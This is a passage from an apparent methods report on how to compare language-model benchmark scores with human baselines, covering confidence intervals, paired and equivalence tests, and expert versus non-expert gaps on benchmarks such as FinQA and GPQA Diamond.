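Two scores can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, each interval extends 5.9 points either way, so the intervals overlap unless the scores are at least 11.8 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so any difference above 8.3 points is significant.

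*Contrasting Diversity Values* used simulations to test the practice of checking whether two 95% intervals overlap. In a typical case, the intervals of two samples from the same population failed to overlap only 0.5% of the time, so the check was about ten times stricter than the usual 5% test. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching that test, but they suit scores with similar standard errors. When the average of five people is far less certain than the model's score, 84% intervals indicate a difference too often.

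### Three volunteers and GPT-4

An early comparison between people and GPT-4 shows how much the result depends on the method. In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) removed the authors' confidence ratings from statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), then asked models and people whether each rating had been low, medium, high or very high.

On 300 statements, GPT-4 scored 47.0% with four labelled examples and 44.3% without them. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.3% according to the paper's main text and 36.2% according to its Appendix E. Answering "high" every time would have scored 33.3%, because 100 of the statements were labelled "high".

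If both scores came from 300 independent answers, the volunteers' interval would be about 31% to 42% and GPT-4's about 41% to 53%. The standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points, and the interval for GPT-4's lead would be about 3 to 18 points, which excludes zero. A reader who checked only whether the two scores' intervals overlap would find no clear difference, because they overlap by roughly half a point.

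Neither calculation is right, because the answers came from only three people. Appendix E says that the researchers presented the volunteers with the test sentences, but not whether each person labelled all 300. Unless some answers were missing, each person probably did, because 326 right answers out of 900 gives the reported 36.2%, while no whole number out of 300 does. Pooling the 900 answers would narrow the human interval to between 33% and 39% and remove its overlap with GPT-4's interval, even though the number of people would still be three.

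The volunteers should be the sampling unit. If all three labelled the same 300 statements, a researcher can subtract each person's score from GPT-4's and calculate a t interval from the three differences. Lacombe and colleagues don't report individual scores, but two invented sets with the right average show what could happen:

| Volunteers' scores | Interval for GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| 34%, 36%, 39% | +4 to +17 points |
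| 30%, 36%, 43% | −5 to +27 points |

With this method, GPT-4's lead stops being significant once the standard deviation of the three human scores exceeds about 4.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points among equally able people answering 300 statements, so fairly small differences in ability would raise it above 4.3. Without the individual scores, nobody can tell whether GPT-4's lead over people like these was reliable.

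Lacombe and colleagues were fairly cautious, describing GPT-4 as "slightly better" than a small sample of people. Their 2025 follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, calls newer models "undeniably better", but it uses the same three volunteers. Its best model without web search scored 48.7%, only 1.7 points above GPT-4's earlier score. The paper also reports that a simple program outperformed the volunteers, scoring 40.7% by guessing the label from words such as "likely". Even if the volunteers had given 300 independent answers, the interval for the program's lead over them would run from about −3 to +12 points.

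With web search, the best model scored 89.3%, 53 points above the human score. Differences among the three people tested could hardly explain a lead that large. But IPCC reports print the confidence label right after each statement, so the model may have found the answers by searching. The result therefore does not show whether models judge scientific confidence better than people do.

### The model in the five-person example

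A common shortcut, checking whether the model's interval excludes the human average, ignores the uncertainty in that average. In the five-person example, the model looks significantly better because its interval of 76% to 90% excludes the human average of 74%, but another five people could easily have averaged 70% or 78%.

The standard error is 4.0 points for the people's average and 3.7 for the model's score, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 3.7²), or 5.4 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval should be larger than 1.96, because the human standard error is estimated from only five people, but smaller than the 2.776 that applies to their average alone. Welch's approximation, a standard method for samples with different variances, gives about 2.16, so the interval for the model's lead is −2 to +22 points.

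| How the calculation treats the human score | Interval for the model's lead |
|---|---|
| 74% is a known constant | +2 to +16 points |
| 74% comes from 500 independent answers | +2 to +18 points |
| 74% is the average of five people | −2 to +22 points |

The estimated lead is 10 points in every row, but only the last row accounts for which people were chosen. To calculate that row, readers need the uncertainty in the human score, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports to include. Under the standard, researchers should also justify the human summary figure if it is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model.

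### Paired comparisons

The people and the model answered the same 100 items, but the calculation above is unpaired and treats them as if they had answered different ones. A researcher can instead subtract each person's score from the model's. The model's leads are 22, 14, 10, 6 and −2 points, and the t interval for the mean lead runs from −1 to +21 points. This is the right interval for a claim about people like these on these particular items, taking the model's answers as given.

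For a claim about similar items, the researcher can also pair the results item by item. For each item, *d* is the model's score (1 or 0) minus the share of people who got it right. The squared standard error of the lead is

SE² = *σ*²(people)/*k* + *s*²(*d*)/*m*

where *k* is the number of people, *m* is the number of items and *s*(*d*) is the standard deviation of *d* across items. Pairing reduces the second part if people and the model find the same items hard.

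Pairing can make a large difference in comparisons between two models. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance of the difference by a third. But pairing does not reduce participant variance. In the five-person example, if the model's results and the share of people who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.3 across items, the standard error of the lead would be about 5.3 points, compared with 5.8 for an unpaired calculation that includes the same sources of variance.

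Pairing is still worth doing because it requires no extra data and shows which items produce the lead. It is simple when the human score is a majority vote, because the vote, like the model's answer, is either right or wrong on each item. McNemar's test then uses only the items where only one of them is right. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model alone is right on 12 and the vote alone on eight. The test calculates how often 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. They would do so about half the time, so the model's four-point lead could easily be luck. The test treats the panel as fixed and doesn't show how another five people would have voted.

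When each person answers only some of a benchmark's items, researchers can compare that person with a model item by item only on those items. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models on Reddit comments containing "they". They had to decide whether the word meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific individual. Each person saw at most 48 of the 174 comments, while the models were tested on all of them, so the best person's score of 95.7% and the 94.5% scored by the best model, Kimi K3, are based on different sets of comments.

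Hartmann rescored models on only the comments that the highest-scoring person had answered. OpenAI's GPT-5, which could request context if it needed it, fell from 93.1% to 87.0%, so these comments were apparently harder than average. The highest model score listed for this subset was 89.9%. The person beat that score by 5.8 points, but some of this lead is probably luck, because it amounts to fewer than three comments and the person was the best of 73.

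### Testing 29 models against nine people

The nine practitioners who averaged 45.0% on 40 *DiagnosticIQ* questions were non-experts only in comparison with the certified specialists who wrote the rules. The researchers recruited them through their own network, looking for people with several years of exposure to air-handling units and chillers at work. Most had operational or monitoring jobs. Six said they had some experience, and three said they had basic familiarity.

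For each of the 29 models, the researchers calculated how likely it would be to get at least as many questions right as it did if its true accuracy were 45.0%, the practitioners' average. Six models scored significantly above 45.0% after a correction for the number of models, but the test does not account for the average's standard error of 4.2 points.

The top model remains ahead of the human score when the calculation includes both sources of error. It scored 80%, a lead of 35 points, and the interval for that lead runs from about 20 to 50 points. After a correction for comparing 29 models, the lower limit is still about 9 points. The lead is less certain for models that scored only slightly above the human score.

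The test was also one-sided, meaning it checked only for models that were better than the practitioners. This makes a model's lead more likely to count as significant. In the five-person example, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true scores were equal) is about 0.09 in a two-sided test and 0.04 in a one-sided test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the model's lead is significant only in the one-sided test. Researchers who use a one-sided test should therefore choose it before they see the results, and say that they did.

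No model was significantly better than the best practitioner. Even the top model's 12.5-point lead gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06 before the correction. With only 40 questions, the study had little chance of detecting a lead of that size.

The top frontier model correctly answered ten of the 12 questions that every practitioner got wrong. If this is the model that scored 80%, those ten questions account for 25 points of its 35-point lead, and it scored 79% on the other 28 questions, compared with 64% for the practitioners. Comparing scores on those 28 questions favours the practitioners, because it leaves out the questions they all failed. But it shows that most of the lead depends on the 12 questions whose answer key is in doubt.

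### Correcting for many models

If 29 models were no better than people and each was compared with them in a separate significance test at the 5% level, there would be a 77% chance that at least one model would look better, assuming the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, which *DiagnosticIQ* used, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 29 models, the p-value for each comparison must be below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, to count as significant.

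Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/29, the next with 0.05/28 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied it to all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points, even though the test has 14,042 questions. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. Paired tests might have found more significant gaps.

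Researchers should correct for every comparison they made, not just those they report. The correction also requires each test to be valid on its own. If the nine practitioners happened to score eight points below what such people usually score, all 29 models would score eight points higher relative to them. Correcting for the number of models does not fix a test that ignores this shared error.

### When "no significant difference" means similar performance

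A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. If the model in the five-person example truly had a 10-point lead over such people, a study of that size would detect it only about 40% of the time. In Miller's example of two models answering 198 questions, the true difference must be 13.2 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Asking each question ten times reduces this to 7.5 points. Asking the model each question repeatedly would help less in a comparison with five people, because it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the human average.

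No statistical test can show that two scores are exactly equal, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. But researchers can decide how small a difference would be too small to matter, and then test whether the true difference is that small. This limit is called the margin. There are two common ways to use it:

- A non-inferiority test asks whether the model is worse than people by no more than the margin. It succeeds if the lower limit of the interval for the model's lead is above minus the margin.
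- An equivalence test asks whether the difference is within the margin in both directions. It succeeds if the whole interval is within those limits. Researchers usually use a 90% interval for this, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

In the five-person example, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from −2 to +22 points. With a margin of 5 points, the model is non-inferior to people like these, but it isn't shown to be equivalent, because its lead could be much larger than 5 points. With a margin of 1 point, it fails the non-inferiority test, because it could be 2 points behind. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the interval can therefore decide whether the model passes.

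The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. They say they feel slightly better when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between treatments may not matter to them. For a benchmark, a company might ask how many extra model errors per hundred questions would make it keep its human staff.

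*Equivalence Tests* observes that psychologists often choose the size of effect they test for according to the number of participants they can afford. An effect size chosen this way reflects what the study can detect rather than how large a difference would matter. Narrower margins require larger samples. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, as in the five-person example, and their true average equals the model's score. Researchers would then need about 30 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and almost 80 people for a margin of 3 points, even if the model's score on the items had no error.

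Hartmann tested the best model on the cases in which "they" means one specific person, using a margin of two percentage points and arguing that a smaller difference would not matter in practice for annotation work. The model passed (p = 0.037). Hartmann selected the 20 people in the human group partly for their high accuracy, which made the test harder for the model. But Hartmann also chose the model because it had the highest accuracy of more than 40 configurations, so its score probably includes some good luck. Testing that model again on new comments would remove this advantage.

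## Why non-experts fall furthest short on numerical and multi-step questions

A non-expert baseline is a particularly poor guide to expert performance on questions that require both specialist knowledge and calculation. On two benchmarks about company finances, professionals scored more than 40 points higher than crowd workers. A model can therefore easily beat the crowd workers and still make three times as many mistakes as a professional.

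### Crowd workers and professionals on FinQA

FinQA consists of 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large American companies. For *FINQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write the questions and the calculations that answer them. One question is about the change in the number of vested shares at Garmin from 2005 to 2006. The text gives the total value of the shares for each year, and a table gives a value per option. The reader has to divide the total value by the value per option for both years and then subtract.

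To measure expert performance, Chen and colleagues gave 200 randomly chosen questions to two other finance professionals, who scored 92.25% and 90.06%, or 91.16% on average. Mechanical Turk workers, two per question, averaged 50.68% on the same questions. The professionals agreed on 92.65% of the questions, but the crowd workers agreed on only about 60%. Both crowd workers can have been right on at most about 51% of the questions, so if agreement means giving the same answer, they must have given the same wrong answer to at least 9%, and a majority vote would not remove those mistakes.

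Two professionals are a very small sample. The t multiplier for two people is 12.7, so the 95% confidence interval for their average score starts at about 77%, which is still 26 points above the crowd workers' score.

Expertise may not account for the whole 40-point gap. Both groups earned $2 per question, but the professionals came from a platform for skilled freelancers, while the crowd workers only had to live in the United States and have a good record on earlier tasks. Because the pay was the same however long an answer took, some crowd workers may have rushed.

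*CONVFINQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned FinQA's multi-step questions into conversations, in which a question may depend on earlier ones. On 200 questions, two experts averaged 89.44% and crowd workers 46.90%. In the full dataset, more than a third of the questions only require the reader to find a number in a financial report. If the sample had the same mix and the crowd workers got all of those right, they would have scored about 19% on the questions that need a calculation. More likely, they also failed to find many of the numbers, either because they lost track of the conversation or because they didn't try very hard.

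### Models above one baseline and below the other

| | FinQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 50.68% | 46.90% |
| Best model in the original paper | 61.24% | 68.90% |
| Same model, given the relevant facts | 70.00% | 77.32% |
| Finance professionals | 91.16% | 89.44% |
| Best of 31 models in a May 2026 paper | 82.74% | 91.87% |

The original models are outdated, but their scores show how much the choice of baseline matters. In 2021, the best FinQA model scored 70.00% when given the sentences and table rows that contained the necessary facts, which was 19 points above the crowd workers and 21 points below the professionals. That comparison favors the model, because people had to find the facts themselves. When the model had to find them too, it scored 61.24%. On ConvFinQA, Chen and colleagues likewise noted that models had surpassed laypeople but not experts.

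*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) reports FinQA scores between 71.0% and 82.7% for 31 recent models. All of them beat the crowd workers by at least 20 points, but none matches the professionals. On ConvFinQA, five of the models scored higher than the professionals, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was 2.4 points ahead. However, GPT-5.2 also graded every model's answers, including its own, and the professionals' score comes from two people on 200 questions, so such a small lead could easily be chance.

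Errors in FinQA's answer key may explain some of the remaining shortfall. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) reviewed 795 test questions derived from FinQA, correcting the answers to 6.9% and clarifying another 7.3%. With the revised questions and new marking rules, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 60.9% to 87.4%. Revising about 14% of the questions can add at most about 14 of those 26.5 points, so the marking rules probably account for much of the rise.

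If the answer key was also wrong on 6.9% of the questions in the professionals' sample, someone who answered every question correctly would have scored only about 93%. The professionals' 91.16% may therefore be close to the highest score that the key allows.

### Where the mistakes come from

Some questions need almost no arithmetic but depend on a convention that laypeople don't know. *FinanceMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that raises its stake in another company from 15% to 50%, and asks how the first company's total liabilities change under "proportionate consolidation". Someone who knows the term adds half of the second company's liabilities to the first company's and gets 900 + 325 − 1,200 = 25. Someone who ignores the second company's liabilities gets −300, and someone who adds all of them gets 350, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

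People can do badly on statistics questions even when they don't have to do any arithmetic. For the StatQA benchmark, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, asked people only to pick the relevant columns of a table and every statistical method that suited the question. Science and engineering postgraduates who were not studying statistics scored 18% without reference material. The most common human mistake was to confuse one kind of statistical task with another and so choose the wrong methods.

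People may also know the formula but use the wrong figures. The average FinQA page has 24 sentences and a six-row table, and more than half of the questions need at least two facts from the page. Garmin's report lists the years from newest to oldest, so a reader who assumes the opposite order gets the sign of the change wrong. Mixed units also cause errors. One question requires expressing $945.5 million as a percentage of a $1.4 billion credit facility, which is 67.5%. The 2021 model divided by 1,000 million instead of 1,400 million and got 94.6%, which looks just as plausible.

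People sometimes forget a figure they have already read. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants built a spreadsheet for a construction job, with crews of two each working three eight-hour days. Many participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the number of hours, and omissions made up 53% of all errors. Panko attributes the omissions to overloaded memory.

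Working on paper would reduce that load. *FinMR* (Deng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined the handwritten drafts of two finance instructors, who scored 91% and 86% on 200 questions. The instructors had circled important information and written short calculations in the margins.

Even the best mathematicians make arithmetic slips without a calculator. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports a test in which six university students had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two only because of small arithmetic errors. The medallist might have scored 100% with a calculator or more time to check, so the 90% score partly reflects the testing conditions.

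Any one of these mistakes usually means a score of zero for the whole question, even if every other step is correct. Blind guesses are also almost never right when the answer is a typed number. Non-experts would therefore score lower on these questions than on multiple-choice ones even if they knew the same proportion of the answers to each.

Marking only the final number can occasionally give credit for incorrect steps. One FinQA question requires the percentage change in the total value of some shares whose average value was $42 in both years. A person who ignores the average value and calculates the change in the number of shares still gets the right answer, −6.4%. But such cases were rare, and the crowd workers' score fell only from 50.68% to 48.17% when Chen and colleagues also marked the steps.

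Long calculations also give people a reason to give up. Most ARC-AGI-3 players who failed a game quit well before the time limit. A worker who sees a five-step problem can enter a rough guess and move on, and the score alone doesn't show whether they tried to solve it.

### How errors accumulate over several steps

A small difference in accuracy per step becomes a large difference over many steps. If each of *N* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, the probability of a right answer is *p*ᴺ.

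| Steps | Right at 95% per step | Right at 99% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 98.0% | 7.8 points |
| 5 | 77.4% | 95.1% | 17.7 points |
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.6 points |
| 40 | 12.9% | 66.9% | 54.0 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 36.0 points |

The gap is widest at around 40 steps, and it shrinks on longer tasks because even the more accurate group usually fails them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents and calculates that, with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make others more or less likely.

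Errors at different steps are often not independent. The 2021 FinQA model answered 67.6% of one-step questions correctly, so independence would imply 46% accuracy on two-step questions and 31% on three-step questions. Its accuracy was 59.1% on two-step questions and 22.8% on those with three or more steps.

People also differ in ability. If half of a group gets every step right and the other half gets 90% of steps right, the average accuracy per step is 95%. The group will average 67% on ten-step questions because the accurate half gets every question right. If everyone got 95% of steps right, the average would be 60%.

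The assumption that experts make only a fifth as many errors per step is also doubtful when the errors are slips. Panko puts the usual error rate for simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a formula, at 1% to 5%. He finds that inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports no significant difference in error rates among three groups: undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. If non-experts make errors in 4% of steps and experts in 2%, the gap over ten steps is 15 percentage points, half the gap in the table.

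Accumulated slips also can't explain the gap on FinQA, because about 59% of its questions need one arithmetic operation, 33% need two and only 8% need more. People who got 95% of operations right would score about 93%. The crowd workers' score corresponds to getting only about 62% of operations right, and the professionals' score to about 94%. The crowd workers' problem was therefore mostly a lack of effort or trouble with steps that the count of operations leaves out, such as knowing what to calculate and finding the figures.

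Experts also do worse on longer problems. *DocMath-Eval* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports an expert score of 91% on simple questions about short documents, whose solutions average 2.1 operations. On complex questions about very long documents, which average 4.9 operations, two Chartered Financial Analysts averaged 76%. The formula predicts about 80% if accuracy per operation stays the same. This close match may be a coincidence, because each expert answered only 25 of the complex questions and the documents were also about 70 times as long. The researchers didn't test non-experts, so nobody can calculate an expert gap from these results.

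### What self-checking changes

The formula assumes that nobody corrects a mistake, but people catch many of their own. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) found that people working on two statistics problems noticed 25 of their 56 errors. About half of the errors they noticed were computational. Among people who thought aloud as they worked, the most common reason for spotting an error was that a calculation gave an extreme result.

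If non-experts catch and fix half of their errors, their accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and their score on ten-step questions rises from 60% to 78%. If experts do the same, their accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and their score rises from 90% to 95%. The gap between the two groups' scores then falls from 31 points to about 17. But if only the experts check their work, the gap grows to 35 points.

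Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas and almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as a missing cost. Self-checking therefore removes most of the slips that experts and non-experts both make, but leaves most of the errors that come from not understanding the problem. Even noticing an extreme result takes some knowledge. A finance professional would probably question a dividend yield of 60%, while someone who has never seen the term might write it down.

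Other people catch some of the mistakes that self-checking misses. In one experiment in *Spreadsheet Errors*, 86% of students working alone made a spreadsheet with at least one error, compared with 27% of groups of three. A baseline could therefore be much higher if people discuss their answers than if they work alone.

### Lack of expertise or lack of a reference book

Two studies tested experts and non-experts with and without reference material, which helps to separate what people know from what they can look up. In FinanceMath, two non-experts and two CFA holders answered 50 questions within three hours without textbooks or the internet, and could then use both resources to correct their mistakes. StatQA tested three postgraduates in statistics and three in other technical subjects, and its reference material explained when each statistical method applies.

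| Benchmark | Reference material | Non-experts | Experts | Expert gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath | No | 58% | 73% | 15 points |
| FinanceMath | Yes | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| StatQA | No | 18.1% | 23.3% | 5.2 points |
| StatQA | Yes | 34.5% | 53.5% | 19.0 points |

On FinanceMath, non-experts with books and the internet scored 11 points higher than experts without them, so a non-expert score with reference material is not a lower bound on an expert score without it. Whether a model outscores non-experts also depends on their access to these materials. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60.9% on FinanceMath, three points above non-experts without reference material and 23 points below non-experts with it.

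The books were only one reason the non-experts gained 26 points. They had also attempted the same questions before, and they were given extra time and told to correct their initial errors. A cleaner test would use different questions for each condition.

Reference material narrowed the gap between experts and non-experts on FinanceMath but widened it on StatQA. One possible reason is that a finance formula is fairly easy to use once found, whereas a list of conditions for statistical tests is most useful to people who already understand them. But the samples are too small to settle this. With two people in each FinanceMath group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +38 points without references and from −4 to +20 with them. The StatQA percentages correspond to 116 answers per group of three, so each group seems to have given only one answer per question, and the spread between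 individuals is unknown.

Researchers who want to measure the effect of expertise should give experts and non-experts the same calculator, references and time. To find out how much these resources help, they can also test each group without the calculator or references, or with less time. If they test non-experts only without a calculator, they can't know how much of the shortfall a calculator would remove.

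### Scores by question type and number of steps

An overall average can hide a large gap between experts and non-experts on one type of question if the gap on another type is small. The table shows the StatQA scores with reference material by question type. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also received information about when each method applies, but it answered a larger sample of 1,163 questions with a similar mix of types.

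| Question type | Questions for people | Non-experts | Experts | Expert gap | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive statistics | 26 | 85% | 92% | 8 points | 89% |
| Correlation | 17 | 53% | 47% | −6 points | 61% |
| Contingency tables (links between categories) | 26 | 0% | 23% | 23 points | 65% |
| Comparing variances | 24 | 8% | 38% | 29 points | 46% |
| Checking a distribution | 23 | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 59% |
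| All | 116 | 34% | 53% | 19 points | 65% |

The non-experts came within eight points of the experts on descriptive statistics, such as averages, but were 35 points behind when they had to choose a test for whether data follow a particular distribution. A benchmark with mostly descriptive questions would have a small overall gap, so its non-expert score would seem a good guide to expert performance.

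GPT-4o's overall lead is just as uneven. It scored 11 points higher than the statistics postgraduates, but about nine of those points came from contingency tables, and it trailed them on descriptive statistics and on checking a distribution. With so few questions of each type, small differences mean little; the non-experts' lead on correlation, for example, is a single question.

Chen and colleagues broke down their FinQA model's score by number of steps but didn't do the same for the human scores. The model scored much lower than its average on questions with three or more steps. The paper doesn't show whether the crowd workers had the same weakness or did badly even on questions that needed only a single division.

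A random sample may also contain too few of the hardest questions. Of 200 random FinQA questions, only about 16 would need three or more steps, and the 95% interval for one person's score on those would be about 22 points either way. Researchers could instead draw 60 questions with one step, 60 with two and 60 with three or more. The margin would then be about 12 points for each type. To estimate the average for the whole benchmark, they can weight the three scores by each type's share of FinQA (59%, 33% and 8%).

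Researchers should label the questions before anyone answers them, so that they can't choose categories that favour the model or the people. The number of operations in the reference solution is a convenient measure of length, but it leaves out the work of finding figures and converting units. Researchers could also label separately whether a question needs specialist knowledge, several facts or a unit conversion, which would help show which of these causes the gap between experts and non-experts.

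The type of question can also determine which experts do best. *Soohak* (2026) is a mathematics benchmark with problems from olympiad to research level. Five teams of five people attempted 79 of its problems, and the strongest team was made up of mathematics majors with olympiad experience rather than researchers with PhDs. The researchers might have come first on a set with more research-level problems.

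## Adding a small group of experts

Researchers can measure the gap between experts and non-experts, instead of assuming it, by having a few experts answer some of the same items. Two or three experts are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they can often show that it exists.

### Estimating the gap

The researchers first draw a random sample of the items, without looking at anyone's answers. The experts get the same instructions, tools and time per item as the non-experts. The researchers then compute both groups' scores on the sampled items only, because the sample may be easier or harder than the full set. They report both scores and the gap between them, with an uncertainty interval for the gap.

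Suppose a researcher draws 40 of the 100 items in the five-person example. On those 40, the non-experts score 60%, 70%, 72.5%, 77.5% and 85%, or 73% on average. The experts average 92.5%, so the estimated gap is 19.5 points. The table shows the 95% interval for the gap, again using Welch's approximation, for three possible sets of expert scores that average 92.5%.

| Number of experts | Their scores | Interval for the expert gap |
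|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90%, 95% | +7 to +32 points |
| 2 | 87.5%, 97.5% | −3 to +42 points |
| 3 | 87.5%, 92.5%, 97.5% | +7 to +32 points |

Even the narrower intervals are 25 points wide, so the researcher can't tell a gap of 10 points from one of 30. But they exclude zero, which rules out parity between people like these on these items. That conclusion is fragile with only two experts, because the two pairs in the table differ by just one item per person, and that is enough to bring zero inside the interval. A third expert is therefore well worth having, unless the gap is as large as on FinQA, where two professionals led by more than 40 points.

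These intervals apply to the 40 sampled items. For all 100 items, the interval for three experts is slightly wider, from +6 to +33 points, if the true gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the non-experts, whose scores vary more than the experts' scores do. If the non-experts' scores keep the same average and spread, testing 20 of them instead of five would narrow the three-expert interval to between +10 and +29 points. Doubling the number of experts to six would only narrow it to between +8 and +31. Testing 15 more non-experts may well cost less than testing three more experts.

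Even if the study shows that experts outperform non-experts, it may not show that they outperform a model. Suppose the model gets 33 of the 40 items right, or 82.5%. The three experts lead it by 5, 10 and 15 points, and the t interval for their average lead runs from −2 to +22 points. Because that interval includes zero, the study wouldn't show that experts outperform the model.

### GPQA and its Diamond subset

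GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023, is probably the best-known benchmark with scores for both experts and non-experts. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. Experts scored 65%, while non-experts scored 34% even though they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. After correcting for guessing with the formula used for HumanVQA, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Half an hour with a search engine evidently didn't make up for the non-experts' lack of training in the subject.

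The non-experts were scientists from other fields, however, rather than ordinary members of the public. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker recalls that the experts tried each other's questions and that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. The 31-point gap is therefore between scientists working inside and outside their own fields. Ordinary adults might have done worse, but probably not by much, since 34% is only nine points above guessing.

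Many researchers now use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This is a reasonable way to find hard questions with reliable answers, because two experts who independently agree with the key are unlikely to share a mistake. But selecting questions this way also builds in part of the gap between expert and non-expert accuracy on the subset.

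Suppose all the questions were equally hard, and every expert had a 65% chance of getting each one right and every non-expert a 34% chance. Two experts and three non-experts try each question, and the researchers keep those that both experts and at most one non-expert got right. On the remaining questions, the experts score 100% and the non-experts about 20%. The gap appears to be 80 points, but new experts and new non-experts would still score 65% and 34% on the same questions.

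Real questions differ in difficulty, so the rule also selects some that favour experts whoever takes the test. Testing new people separates this effect from luck. OpenAI did this for the experts in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), recruiting new ones with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

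LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 81.3% for the original experts on Diamond. (The selection rule must have had exceptions, or this would be 100%.) If the figure is right, the new experts scored more than 11 points lower than the original experts, whose answers had helped select the questions. That selection would raise the original experts' scores relative to the new experts', but the two groups may also have differed in ability or effort.

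In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scored 77.3% on Diamond with a single attempt per question, above the new experts but below the original ones. OpenAI compared it with the new experts, which was the fairer choice. It concluded that o1 had surpassed them but warned that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The announcement's text doesn't give the number of experts or their score, and readers need both to judge how certain the lead was.

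Other reports attach human scores to the wrong questions or the wrong people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the human scores of 65% and 34% from the wider GPQA study beside model scores on Diamond. *FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI, cites an expert baseline of 70% and credits it to the original GPQA paper, though that figure is closer to what OpenAI's own recruits scored. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Diamond, higher than all of these figures, so the errors no longer affect whether the model outscores people, but they change the gap by up to 16 points.

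### Who counts as an expert

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers should specify what kind of expert a baseline refers to, since outsiders otherwise can't interpret a comparison with "experts". A job title or doctorate is not enough, because a specialist in one part of a field may know little about another.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this in *SciPredict* by assigning each participant questions close to their specialism. The benchmark's questions are about the results of 405 recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers recruited scientists who had not written the questions, and about three quarters of them had doctorates.

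The match was looser than that description suggests. The published list of specialisms includes zoology under particle physics and "digital technologies applied to education" under catalysis. A zoologist answering a particle physics question would count as a non-expert in GPQA but as an expert here. Mismatches like this probably lower the expert score, which makes it easier for a model to beat.

The scientists were right about 20% of the time: 26.00% in physics, 23.15% in biology and 8.82% in chemistry. These percentages fit 26 right answers out of 100, 47 out of 203 and 9 out of 102, which would mean each of the 405 questions was answered once. The published breakdown of qualifications fits a group of 39 people, who would have answered about ten questions each.

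Each person answered so few questions that pooling the answers does little harm. The Wilson interval for 82 right answers out of 405 is about 17% to 24%, and the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. If we treat the answers as independent, the interval for the best model's lead over the scientists is about 0 to 12 points. Sehwag and colleagues describe the models as roughly on par with the experts, and as exceeding them in some cases. The data support the first description better, but the interval is too wide to show that the best model and the scientists are equally good.

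The scientists showed some skill despite scoring only 20%. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered very feasible. Dooskin's practitioners, by contrast, did no better than chance at picking the winners of A/B tests. The SciPredict score can't provide an expert gap because the comparison has no non-expert group. Giving the same questions to scientists from other fields, as in GPQA, would supply that group.

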